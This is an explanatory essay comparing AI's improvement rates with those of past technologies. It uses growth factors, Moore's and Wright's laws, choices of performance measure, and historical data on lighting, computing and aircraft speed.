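# How fast AI improves compared with past technologies

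## Growth rates, Moore's law and Wright's law

People who work in artificial intelligence (AI) often say that no earlier technology improved as fast. Engineers and economists have tracked technical improvement since at least the 1930s, for aircraft, chemicals, computer chips, solar panels and many other products, so the claim can be checked against many past cases. Whether it holds depends on how one computes the rate of improvement and what one measures.

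Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip) on a chip doubles about every two years. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, made a similar-sounding claim in his February 2025 post *Three Observations*, writing that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Moore's law describes the number of parts in a product, whereas Altman's claim describes the price of a service of constant quality. A chip with twice the transistors may cost more than its predecessor and need not do twice the work. The price of an AI service can fall because chips improve, because the software needs fewer operations, or because sellers accept thinner margins. Expressing both rates in the same unit does not by itself make the two quantities comparable.

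### Growth factors, doubling times and the exponent k

A quantity that improves at a steady proportional rate follows the equation

Q(t) = Q0·exp(kt)

where Q0 is its starting value, t is time in years and k is the improvement rate. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, use this form for technologies in general. The growth factor is the ratio of the quantity at the end of a year to the quantity at the start. It equals exp(k), so k is the natural logarithm of the growth factor. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by k, or about 0.693/k.

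A quantity that doubles every two years has an annual growth factor of √2, or 1.41, so it grows 41% a year and k, the natural logarithm of the growth factor, is 0.35. When a price falls, growth is measured by how much a fixed sum of money buys. If the price falls 90% in a year, a dollar buys ten times as much, so the growth factor is 10 and k is ln 10, or 2.30.

| Rate as people usually state it | Growth factor per year | Rise per year | Same rate as a yearly price fall | k | Doubling time |
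|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling in ten years | 1.07 | 7% | 7% | 0.07 | 120 months |
| Doubling in two years | 1.41 | 41% | 29% | 0.35 | 24 months |
| Doubling in 18 months | 1.59 | 59% | 37% | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Doubling in one year | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.69 | 12 months |
| Cost halves in eight months | 2.83 | 183% | 65% | 1.04 | 8 months |
| Fivefold a year | 5 | 400% | 80% | 1.61 | 5.2 months |
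| Price falls 90% a year | 10 | 900% | 90% | 2.30 | 3.6 months |

For slow technologies, it makes little difference whether "percent per year" refers to the rise, the price fall or k, since all three are about 7% in the top row. In the bottom row, the same rate can correctly be given as a 900% rise, a 90% fall or a k of 230%. Price falls bunch together as they approach 100%, so going from 90% to 95% a year looks like a small step even though it doubles the growth factor from 10 to 20. Percentage rises exaggerate the differences between fast rates instead. A 900% rise is 22 times the 41% of Moore's law, but the ratio of the two k's is 6.6, which means the AI price halves between six and seven times in the time the transistor count takes to double once.

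The published estimates of Singh and colleagues have this ambiguity. They run from 1.9% a year, for hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8% a year, for software that manages client-server networks. Each percentage could be a yearly rise or 100 times k. The slowest gives a yearly growth factor of 1.019 either way, but the fastest gives 3.3 if it is a yearly rise and 9.9 if it is 100 times k. Their equation treats k as the rate, which favours the higher figure, but they also describe exponential growth as a constant yearly percentage increase.

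Similar estimates can also look different because they use different units. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post about large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots), collects three estimates of how fast better methods cut the computation needed for a given result. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that this computation halves about every 8 months, which is a factor of about 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year, and a group of researchers estimated about 3× a year. The post treats these as nearly the same result, which is fair for a single year. Over five years, however, a yearly factor of 2.8 compounds to about 180 and a yearly factor of 4 to about 1,000.

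### Moore's law

Gordon Moore first described the trend in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), when he directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. He tracked the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component, not the largest number anyone could fit on a chip. Adding components makes each one cheaper at first, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. Past some point, more of the chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again. Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 in 1965 and wrote that it had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year". He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

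In the same article, Moore also forecast that a component would cost a tenth as much to manufacture in 1970 as in 1965, though people quote this forecast less often. A tenfold fall in five years is a growth factor of 1.58 a year (k = 0.46), noticeably slower than the factor of 2 for the number of components on the same chips. The cost forecast is more comparable to Altman's claim, since both concern what money buys. Altman reports a tenfold fall in one year instead of five, so the AI rate is five times as fast by this comparison and 6.6 times as fast when compared with transistor counts.

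The yearly doubling had held through 1975. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) separated the growth into its causes to see whether it could continue. The number of components per chip had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had allowed about 32 times as many components in the same space. Together these account for a factor of 640, which leaves a factor of about 100 for what he called circuit and device cleverness, mostly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface.

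k is convenient here because when contributions multiply, their k's add. Over the 16 years, area contributed 0.19, finer lines 0.22 and cleverness 0.29. The total is 0.69, or a doubling every year. Moore saw no reason for area or line width to slow down soon, but he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Without cleverness, k is 0.40, or a doubling about every 21 months. He estimated that the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, an online history of the forecast, adds that his newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips, so part of the revision came from a change in the mix of products.

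Moore's law is also stated as a doubling every 18 months, the version Altman used in the passage of his post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The figure comes from David House, an Intel executive, who was forecasting chip performance, not transistor count. Over ten years, the 1965 version gives growth by a factor of about 1,000, House's gives 100 and the 1975 revision gives 32.

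All of these are observations about one industry, extended forward, rather than laws of nature, and researchers have since applied the name to other industries. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time, including beer production and offshore gas pipelines. They quote Bill Gates's remark that exponential improvement is rare, but disagree because many technologies in their data improve exponentially, although information technology does so unusually fast. An exponential curve in AI data is therefore no evidence that AI is exceptional, though a very large k might be.

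### Wright's law

Moore's law has time on the horizontal axis. An older tradition puts production there. Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright, published graphs in 1936 of the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales the curves came out straight, as Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, recounts. A straight line on such axes is a power law, which *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) sets beside Moore's exponential as one of the two standard descriptions of technical progress:

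C = C0·x^(−b)

Here C0 is the cost of the first unit, x is cumulative production (all units made so far) and b is a positive exponent. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever the value of x. The learning rate is the fraction by which cost falls at each doubling, so it equals 1 − 2^(−b).

Suppose b is one third and the first airplane takes 100,000 hours of labour. The second then takes about 79,000 hours, the fourth 63,000 and the eighth 50,000, a learning rate of about 21%. Aircraft planners called this the "Minus One-third Curve", for the exponent, or the "Eighty Per Cent Curve", for the share of the hours that remains each time cumulative output doubles. RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* gives both names.

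Mishina examines the B-17 bombers that Boeing built in Seattle during the Second World War. The five airplanes from September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316. Fitting Wright's formula to 40 months of data gives b = 0.472, which corresponds to a 27.9% fall in hours per airplane with each doubling of cumulative output (2^(−0.472) = 0.721).

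The fitted rate of 27.9% per doubling overstates how far the labour hours fell. Judging by Boeing's output figures, the plant must have delivered at least about 4,000 of these bombers by August 1944, more than nine doublings from the first five. Nine successive falls of 27.9% would have cut the hours about nineteenfold, but they fell about ninefold. Mishina warns that the errors of the fitted curve are not independent from month to month, so the estimate of b is unreliable. The price the government paid fell much less than the labour hours, from $242,200 for the first of the production bombers to $144,824 for the last, a drop of 40%, because materials made up most of the cost and the later airplanes were better armed.

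Many writers attribute the pattern to learning by doing, but its cause is harder to establish. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, reports that Wright took care not to describe his result as a learning curve, and that the idea had figured in military procurement for at least a decade before his article. Mishina notes that Wright's own list of reasons, which includes practised workers, less setup time and more tooling, matches Adam Smith's account of the division of labour almost point for point. That would make the pattern an effect of the scale of production, not of accumulated experience. Scale and experience are difficult to separate because cumulative output is the sum of past output, and in most data sets output and cumulative output rise together.

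A smaller disagreement concerns what Wright plotted. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, an Air Force thesis, takes his hypothesis to concern the average labour cost of all airplanes made so far, while Mishina refers to the cost of the Nth airplane. The choice makes little difference to the learning rate. If the average cost falls as N^−b, the cost of the latest airplane soon approaches a fixed fraction, 1 − b, of that average, so it falls with the same exponent.

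### When the two laws fit the same data

Moore's law and Wright's law look like rival theories, one driven by the calendar and the other by production. In 1979 Sahal pointed out that under a common condition nobody can tell them apart, as Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, explain. Suppose cost falls exponentially at rate m while cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g:

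C(t) = C0·exp(−mt) and x(t) = x0·exp(gt)

where C0 and x0 are now the cost and the cumulative production at time zero. Solving the production equation for time gives t = ln(x/x0)/g. Putting that into the cost equation gives

C = C0·(x/x0)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m/g. The logarithm of cost forms a straight line when plotted against either time or the logarithm of production.

Lafond and colleagues estimated m, g and b separately for 51 products, so the identity can be checked against their estimates. The table converts some of their results into growth factors and learning rates. For products with cost data, improvement is measured in units per dollar.

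| Product | Years of data | Improvement, growth factor | Cumulative production, growth factor | m/g | b as fitted | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 1.65 | 1.79 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | 1.56 | 1.89 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Solar panels | 41 | 1.13 | 1.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 19 | 1.04 | 1.43 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |
| Milk | 78 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 2.86 | 2.59 | 83% |

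The agreement is close for solar panels and chips but poor for wind turbines, whose production grew too unevenly to meet Sahal's condition of steady growth. Nagy and colleagues found that the identity held for most of their 62 technologies, and the two laws forecast costs about equally well for them.

Milk has the highest learning rate in the table and the slowest yearly improvement. This is partly an artefact. Lafond and colleagues had to infer how much producers had made before the data began, which inflates b for slow-growing products, and for milk they used a measure of performance instead of cost. Even so, a high learning rate doesn't imply fast yearly improvement. Sahal's result can be rearranged as m = b·g, so a technology can improve quickly each year either because each doubling of cumulative production brings a large saving or because the doublings come fast.

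This matters for AI because production is growing very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year (g = 0.92). If the cumulative output of a product with the modest exponent of solar panels, 0.38 (a learning rate of 23%), grew that fast, the product would improve at k = 0.35, the pace of Moore's law. This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for AI chips, but it shows that a high yearly rate of improvement may reflect fast-growing production more than anything unusual about the technology.

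The two laws give different forecasts when the growth of production changes. If yearly output stopped growing, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law. Under Wright's law they would fall more and more slowly, since each doubling of total production would take longer than the last. Wartime production is useful for comparing the laws because orders jumped for reasons that had little to do with cost. Singh and colleagues report a study of American military products in the Second World War in which experience and the passage of time each explained roughly half of the fall in costs. In peacetime, as Lafond and colleagues acknowledge, lower prices can also raise production by attracting more buyers.

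### The quantities that describe AI

AI progress can be measured in at least five ways. The first is the price-performance of chips, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. The second is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods cut the computation needed for a fixed result. The third is developers' spending, which shows up in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI finds that training compute grows fivefold a year for leading language models, but that growth reflects both larger budgets and better chips. The fourth is the price users pay for a fixed capability, which *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates falls 5 to 10 times a year because of better hardware, better algorithms and market forces. The fifth is measured ability, such as test scores and the length of the tasks a model can finish, which doesn't always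 have a growth factor. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score per model, has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since models trained to reason step by step appeared. Because points on this scale add rather than multiply and its zero is a convention, that rate has no k to compare with that of Moore's law. Altman's rule of thumb in *Three Observations* is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it. Under that rule, multiplying the resources by the same factor every year would produce this kind of steady gain in points.

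## Choosing a measure that can be compared across technologies

A technology's rate of improvement depends on the figure of merit, the quantity chosen to represent its performance. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University give three rates for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Between 1999 and 2017, its capacity grew 128-fold and its bandwidth (the amount of data it delivers per second) grew 20-fold, while its latency (the wait before data arrive) improved by a factor of only 1.3. The yearly growth factors are 1.31, 1.18 and 1.015. DRAM could therefore be called fast-improving based on its capacity or nearly stagnant based on its latency.

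### Lienhard's conditions and the break in the 1830s

Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, faced this problem when he compared rates of improvement across almost six centuries. He notes that a steam power plant might improve in total horsepower, power-to-weight ratio or thermal efficiency, which is the share of the fuel's heat that becomes useful work. He chose thermal efficiency because anyone who pays for fuel wants more of it. Engineers of the time recorded a similar measure, the work an engine did per bushel of coal. Converted to modern units, their figures give an efficiency of 0.63% for the early Newcomen engines and 12.7% for an engine at a Cornish mine in 1835.

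Lienhard includes a measure only if it can be quantified, technologists have been trying to improve it, and only ingenuity and the state of supporting technology limit it. Travel speed qualifies, but the number of passengers per vehicle does not, because he doubts that anyone much wanted to raise it. He also excludes size for its own sake, such as turbine capacity or building height, but includes well depth because drillers go deeper to find oil. A series ends when further inventions cannot keep improving the technology, or when a different kind of technology replaces it, as electrical timekeeping replaced clockwork.

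He measures improvement over a technologist's working life, which he takes to be 30 years. If a quality improves n-fold in that time, then k = ln(n)/30. The table converts ten of his 14 cases.

| Technology and measure | Period | Improvement per 30 years | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95× | 1.02 |
| Steam plant, thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5× | 1.03 |
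| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86× | 1.02 |
| Well drilling, depth | 1841–1962 | 2.52× | 1.03 |
| Refrigeration, coldness | 1860–1936 | 21.5× | 1.11 |
| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1× | 1.08 |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets, height | 1926–1957 | 807× | 1.25 |
| Particle accelerators, particle energy | 1930–1960 | 100,000× | 1.47 |
| Computers, bits per addition time | 1945–1970 | 1 trillion× | 2.51 |
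| Integrated circuits, components | 1959–1976 | 2 billion× | 2.04 |

Technologies that began before the 1830s roughly doubled in quality over a working life. After that, the later a technology began, the faster it tended to improve. Lienhard measures this with the time constant, 1/k, which is the time a quality takes to grow by a factor of e (2.72). It was about 40 years for technologies that began before about 1832, then shrank by a factor of e for every 36 years later that a technology began. He thinks advances in technology had begun to speed up further advances, helped by the rise of industrial research laboratories. He adds that each technology keeps the rate it started with. Land transport, for example, kept improving at its old pace long after the 1830s.

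Some of that constancy comes from Lienhard's own conditions. The efficiency of steam plant flattened after about 1850, so he declared the technology complete and ended the series. The integrated circuit, which is also on his list, is a counterexample because its yearly doubling was already slowing to the two-year doubling that Moore had forecast in 1975. The evidence for a break in the 1830s is also thin, since only four of the 14 cases began before it. Lienhard extended the trend to devices invented in 1979 and got improvement by a factor of e every eight months, or 4.5 a year. The same formula gives a factor of about 37 a year for a technology invented in 2010. It is a poor standard for judging AI, because even Altman's tenfold yearly fall in price would count as slow.

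### Koh and Magee's functional measures

Lienhard started a new series whenever a new kind of device took over. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, instead follow a function across the different devices that perform it. They classify functions by what a technology handles (matter, energy or information) and what it does with it (mainly storing, moving or transforming it, but possibly also exchanging or controlling it). A truck moves matter, a battery stores energy and a calculator transforms information. Koh and Magee covered storing, moving and transforming information in 2006 and energy in 2008, but did not measure matter.

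Most of their scores are trade-off measures, which divide useful output by an input people have to economise on. For energy storage, these are watt-hours per litre, per kilogram and per dollar. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, argues that such measures best reflect the opportunities for new products, and that one reason Moore succeeded as a forecaster was that he chose a measure of this kind. The table shows their results per dollar, adjusted for inflation.

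| Function | Information | Period | Growth factor | Energy | Period | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | Information stored | 1920–2004 | 1.26 | Watt-hours | 1950–2005 | 1.03 |
| Moving | Bandwidth, allowing for cable length | 1850–2004 | 1.19 | Watts × kilometres | 1889–2005 | 1.04 |
| Transforming | Calculations per second | 1890–2004 | 1.31 | Watts | 1896–2002 | 1.06 |

The table uses Koh and Magee's annual percentages as year-over-year increases. If they were treated as the continuous growth rate k instead, the highest annual factor would rise from 1.31 to 1.36 and the low ones would barely change.

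In every row, information technologies improved faster than energy technologies, and they have done so since the telegraph. Koh and Magee suggest, without ruling out other causes, that engineers can improve the parts of an information system separately, whereas changing one part of an engine or a power grid disturbs the others through heat, losses and mismatched loads. This difference might also explain the acceleration Lienhard found, even if new technologies in general did not speed up, if his later cases include more devices that handle information. It can't explain all of the acceleration, since rockets and particle accelerators also improved fast, though his measures for those two, height and particle energy, are not divided by any input.

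A language model transforms information, so under this scheme its closest comparison in the table is calculation. Growth by a factor of 1.3 a year would be extraordinary for an engine but is about average for calculating machines over a century.

A technology that improves quickly can still perform worse than its rivals. The energy capacitors store per kilogram grew by a factor of 1.15 a year, against 1.03 for batteries, but in 2005 capacitors still stored only about a hundredth as much as the best batteries. Mechanical and electronic information storage improved exponentially for decades before it overtook printed paper in information stored per dollar, in about 1990. Which technology leads can also depend on whether performance is measured per kilogram or per dollar. In 2005, lithium batteries stored the most energy per kilogram, but no battery had yet beaten the old lead-acid type in energy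 stored per dollar.

Trade-off measures miss changes in anything left out of the ratio. Engines made very little progress in watts per dollar over the last 60 years of the data. Koh and Magee think this is probably because buyers and regulators began to demand fuel economy, quietness and clean exhaust, which cost money but don't increase power.

### Four tests of comparability

**Output per input versus size.** Some quantities, such as the size of turbines, grow mainly because people build bigger things. The think tank ITIF (2013) objects to energy use as a measure of progress for a similar reason, since a driver may use more energy than a passenger on a high-speed train and still arrive later. Koh and Magee find that for power lines, power carried multiplied by distance grew by a factor of 1.13 a year from 1889 to 2005, which compounds to nearly two million. Per dollar of construction cost,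 the annual factor is 1.04, which compounds to about 130. The difference arises because higher voltages and longer lines delivered more but also cost far more to build. Koh and Magee acknowledge that the cost data are poor, so the second factor is uncertain, but even a large error would leave a wide gap between the two.

**Ratio scales.** Percentage growth makes sense only on a ratio scale, where zero means "none". In 1860 the best documented refrigerator reached about −40 degrees, which is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. By 1908 physicists had liquefied helium at −269 °C, or −452 °F. Someone who measured coldness in degrees below zero would find a 6.7-fold improvement in Celsius and an 11.3-fold improvement in Fahrenheit, or growth factors of 1.04 and 1.05 a year for the same achievement. Lienhard avoids this by taking the reciprocal of absolute temperature and subtracting its value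 at room temperature, so that a machine that cools nothing scores zero. On his scale the improvement is 251-fold (1.12 a year). Without the subtraction it would be 55-fold (1.09 a year), so even a sensible choice of zero needs to be stated.

If a measure has an upper limit, its growth factor must fall towards 1 as it nears that limit. Thermal efficiency cannot exceed 100%, and the second law of thermodynamics sets the limit lower still. Steam engines could improve 20-fold between Newcomen's day and 1835 because they started below 1%. By 1902 the best plant had reached 26.8%, so even a perfect machine would have been less than four times better. Sometimes inverting the measure removes the limit. A clock's error cannot fall below zero, but the number of days it runs before it is a second out can rise indefinitely, and Lienhard used that measure. A limit should come from physics or the definition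 of the measure, not from the shape of a curve. Magee fitted an S-shaped curve, which levels off, to Moore's original data and got a limit below 10,000 components per chip. By 2008 the industry had reached about a billion.

**Record performances should not be compared with the performance of products people ordinarily bought.** Lienhard's record of land speed runs from a steam car that reached 17 miles per hour in 1803 to Craig Breedlove's 614 in 1965, a 36-fold gain and a growth factor of 1.022 a year. But Breedlove was driving a jet-powered car built to break records. For a motorist cruising at 60 that year, the gain over the steam car was 3.5-fold, or 1.008 a year. Koh and Magee also fit their trends to the highest value in each period. Records are a fair measure of what engineers can do, and they are often the only data that survive from early years.

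### Equal percentages and unequal usefulness

A measure can pass all four tests and still mislead, because a doubling in one technology may matter far more to people than a doubling in another. In 1999 Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed that usefulness is the logarithm of technology. Written out, with U for usefulness and Q for performance,

U = a·ln(Q) + c

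where a and c are constants. If Q grows exponentially at rate k, then U rises by the same amount, a·k, every year, much like the steady gain in points under Altman's rule of thumb for AI. The State of Me's *Classen’s law* (2009), a blog post, draws the further consequence that exponential growth in usefulness would take doubly exponential growth in technology, and its author gives this as a reason for doubting a technological singularity (a runaway acceleration of progress).

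Claasen's law does not support statements such as "twice as useful", because the result depends on the unit of measurement. In one common illustration, a computer with 128 megabytes of memory needs 128 times as much, about 16 gigabytes, to become twice as useful. That figure comes from taking the logarithm of the number of megabytes. Counting the same memory in kilobytes gives about 16 terabytes, a thousand times more. Only the usefulness added per doubling, a·ln 2, is independent of the unit, and the law gives no value for a. Two technologies with the same k add equal usefulness only if they also have the same a, and there is no reason to expect that of memory chips and aircraft engines.

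The law is a rule of thumb, but it fits some familiar complaints. Buxton (2001), in *Less is More (More or Less)*, finds that the way people use computers had progressed little since the Xerox Star of 1981, the first commercial computer with a graphical interface, despite the perception of huge progress. Nintil, a blog, collected charts of engineering performance for engines, solar cells, lamps and many other technologies, and found no general slowdown around 1970, when growth in economic productivity began to weaken. Its author says the two findings are compatible.

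Economists argue for pricing the service people want. For lighting, that means the price of a given amount of light, which William Nordhaus calculated, rather than the price of a lamp. His *The Progress of Computing* argues for constant-quality prices for the same reason, since a computer that costs the same as last year's but does more has become cheaper. Early studies of this kind found that computer prices fell 15 to 30% a year, a growth factor of 1.18 to 1.43 in what a dollar buys. More recent official estimates, at the time he wrote, showed falls of 25 to 45% a year, a factor of 1.33 to 1.82. One way to adjust for quality is the hedonic approach, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature of a product. *Measurement of the evolution of technology* (Coccia, 2018) lists it among several traditions of measuring technical advance.

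Prices also help estimate the constant missing from Claasen's law. Suppose Q units of a service are worth a·ln(Q) dollars to a buyer and each unit costs p. The buyer keeps buying until one more unit is worth only its price, so a/Q = p. Under these assumptions, the buyer's total spending, pQ, equals a, and each halving of the price is worth 0.69 times that amount. If people spend more on the service as it gets cheaper, its usefulness is growing faster than the logarithm of Q.

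Weighting a technology's growth factor by its share of spending therefore shows how much the improvement matters to the whole economy. One reader of Nintil's post illustrated this with rough shares. If grain made up 36% of an eighteenth-century economy, a 5% gain in grain productivity raised total output by 1.8%. If healthcare makes up 10% of a modern economy, a 5% gain across all of it would raise output by 0.5%.

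Measuring the price of a service has drawbacks too, because profit margins also affect prices and someone still has to decide what counts as the same quality. Crawford (2021) doubts that any one narrow measure can capture economic progress and prefers a dashboard of several broad ones. For AI, too, a performance measure and a price together tell us more than either alone.

### A checklist for AI figures

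Before setting an AI growth factor beside one for an older technology, a reader can ask:

1. Does anyone want more of this quantity? Developers would happily shrink a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) if the results stayed as good, so the parameter count is a poor figure of merit.
2. What does the figure divide by? Training compute is a size. Computing speed per dollar is a trade-off measure.
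3. Does zero mean "none"? It does for the length of a task in minutes, but not for points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
4. Is there a ceiling? The share of test questions answered correctly stops at 100%, so the error rate belongs beside it.
5. Does the series follow the best model of each date or the models most people use, and does the older series do the same?
6. Does each series follow one technique or a whole function? A decade of one kind of AI model is a poor match for a century of calculation that ran from mechanical devices to chips.
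7. How much do buyers spend on the service, and is that sum growing? Without an answer, the growth factor is no guide to how useful the improvement has been.

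## How fast lighting, aircraft, solar panels and computers improved

Artificial light has one of the longest records of any technology. People have always wanted more of it, and lumens measure the output of both a campfire and an electric bulb.

### Light per watt and light per hour of work

Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy, calculates in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* that the light indoor lamps give per watt rose 2.6% a year from 1881 to 2014. This is an annual growth factor of 1.026, or about a 30-fold increase over the 133 years. He calculates an annual growth factor of 1.031 for outdoor lamps, among which low-pressure sodium lamps gave the most light per watt.

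Most of the gain in efficiency came from replacing one kind of lamp with another. According to HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, filament bulbs improved from 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 to 14.2 in 1990, or by a factor of only 1.016 a year. The compact fluorescent bulbs of 1992 gave 68.3, nearly five times as much. British figures in Our World in Data's *Light at Night* show the same pattern earlier. Candles improved by a factor of 1.005 a year between 1700 and 1900, and gas lamps by 1.017 between 1800 and 1950. Average efficiency across all British lighting rose faster than either, from 30 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour in 1700 to 25,000 in 2000, or by a factor of 1.023 a year, because people moved from candles to gas and then to electricity. (A lumen-hour is one lumen of light for one hour.) The figure for 2000 equals 25 lumens per watt, well below the fluorescent bulb of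 1992, because it averages all the lamps in use rather than the best on sale.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, asked what light had cost the people who used it. He tracked down price data from ancient Babylon, and to find out how much light the Babylonians got for their money he lit a primitive oil lamp in his dining room and measured it with a light meter, as NPR's *The History of Light* (2019) recounts. Leaving out the cost of the lamp itself, the calculation comes down to

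H = 1,000·p/(e·w)

where H is the hours of work that buy 1,000 lumen-hours, p is the price of a watt-hour of fuel or electricity, e is the efficacy of the lamp and w is the hourly wage.

Nordhaus estimated, as reported by HumanProgress, that buying the same amount of light took 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours, less than half a second, in 1992. The amount of light an hour's work could buy therefore grew 45,000-fold in 192 years, or 5.7% a year. It grew 3.3% a year in the nineteenth century and 8.5% a year from 1900 to 1992.

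Part of this figure comes from efficacy, which rose by a factor of 900 between 1800 and 1992, according to a passage from Nordhaus quoted by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER). The remaining factor of about 50 must have come mainly from energy getting cheaper relative to wages. In terms of k, efficacy contributed 0.035 and the price of energy in hours of work contributed 0.020. Part of the second figure reflects better mines and power stations, but part reflects rising wages across the whole economy, which had many causes besides lighting. Efficacy is therefore the cleaner measure for comparing technologies, though the price of light in hours of work better reflects what the change was worth to people.

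Lighting improved far more slowly before 1800. Nordhaus estimates that efficacy rose 0.04% a year from Babylonian lamps to early nineteenth-century candles. The average rate of improvement therefore depends heavily on the starting date. Our World in Data puts the British price of a million lumen-hours at about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both in 2000 prices. This is a 16,000-fold fall, compared with Nordhaus's 45,000-fold one, but it took seven centuries, so the growth factor averages only 1.013 a year.

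By the definition of the lumen, efficacy also cannot exceed 683 lumens per watt, and a lamp can approach that figure only by giving pure green light. The limit for white light is considerably lower, so the 900-fold gain since 1800 cannot happen again.

### Why price indexes missed most of the fall

A consumer price index is meant to measure changes in the cost of maintaining the same standard of living. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, explain why official indexes fail to do this when products are new. Nordhaus's study of light is the first paper in the volume they edited. They write that the official index in the United States and most other countries includes no estimate of the value of new products, and that these products are often added many years late, after their early improvement and price cuts are over.

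Suppose gaslight costs a quarter as much per lumen-hour as candlelight, and a statistician switches a price index from candles to gas, joining the two series so that the index doesn't jump at the switch. If neither price changes, the index stays flat, although a household that made the same switch now pays 75% less for the same amount of light. The efficiency of candles less than tripled between 1700 and 1900, while the average British lamp became about 830 times as efficient between 1700 and 2000, so an index joined this way would miss most of the improvement.

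Even Nordhaus's price leaves out benefits that Bresnahan and Gordon would count, namely the time people saved by not having to trim wicks and clean lamps, and the evenings they could now use for work or leisure. Bresnahan and Gordon also warn that asking people today how much they would mind losing modern goods overstates what the goods were worth to people who had never had them, because people's habits now depend on those goods.

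Bresnahan and Gordon illustrate the overall bias in official price indexes with the Sears mail-order catalogues of 1893 and 1993. According to the indexes, an American needed more than ten times as much money in 1993 to live as well as in 1893. Bresnahan and Gordon think most people who compared the catalogues would choose a much lower number, perhaps three, five or seven. If the right number is five rather than ten, the indexes overstated inflation by about 0.7 percentage points a year. That error is modest for the whole economy, but it can be far larger for a single product that changed as much as lighting.

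### Aircraft: two spurts and a plateau

The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale has certified speed records since the first years of powered flight. The table gives the record at the end of each decade for aircraft that take off under their own power.

| End of year | Record, km/h | Growth factor per year over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 110 | |
| 1920 | 313 | 1.11 |
| 1930 | 576 | 1.06 |
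| 1940 | 755 | 1.03 |
| 1950 | 1,080 | 1.04 |
| 1960 | 2,456 | 1.09 |
| 1970 | 3,332 | 1.03 |
| 1980 | 3,530 | 1.01 |
| 1990 to 2020 | 3,530 | 1.00 |

The airspeed record grew by an average factor of 1.054 a year from 1910 to 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane set the record that still stands. No single exponential fits the series well. Growth slowed through the 1930s as propeller tips neared the speed of sound, where propellers lose much of their thrust. Jet engines removed that limit, and growth sped up again, especially in the 1950s, when fighters became supersonic. At three times the speed of sound, friction and compression heat an aircraft's skin so much that ordinary aluminium alloys weaken. Air forces also had less reason to pay for more speed once missiles and satellites could do some of the same jobs.

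The speed record also depends on which aircraft count. In 1967 the rocket-powered X-15 reached about 7,270 km/h, twice the SR-71's record, but a bomber had carried it into the air. Including it would raise the peak speed and make the plateau that followed even longer.

IEEE Spectrum gives Smil's figure of 5.6% a year for the speed of intercontinental travel, though people often quote it as the growth of aircraft speed. The series starts with an ocean liner at about 35 km/h in 1900 and ends with the Boeing 707 jetliner at 885 km/h in 1958. Smil's percentages appear to be continuous growth rates (k), since he gives a doubling every 18 months as 46%, so the annual growth factor here is 1.057. Much of the gain comes from travellers changing from ships to aeroplanes, since the liner was the last stage of a mature technology and the jet was a new one. It is legitimate to measure the speed of crossing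 an ocean across different machines, as Koh and Magee would. However, the series doesn't measure how quickly aircraft got faster, although its growth factor happens to be close to the 1.054 of the airspeed record.

Airliners have barely got faster since 1958. Smil notes that the Boeing 787 cruises only a few per cent faster than the 707. Extending the travel series to 2026 at the 707's speed lowers its growth factor from 1.057 to 1.026. Technology was not the only barrier to faster travel, since Concorde carried passengers at more than twice the 707's speed from 1976 to 2003. But Concorde burned a lot of fuel per seat, and its sonic boom kept it from flying supersonically over most land.

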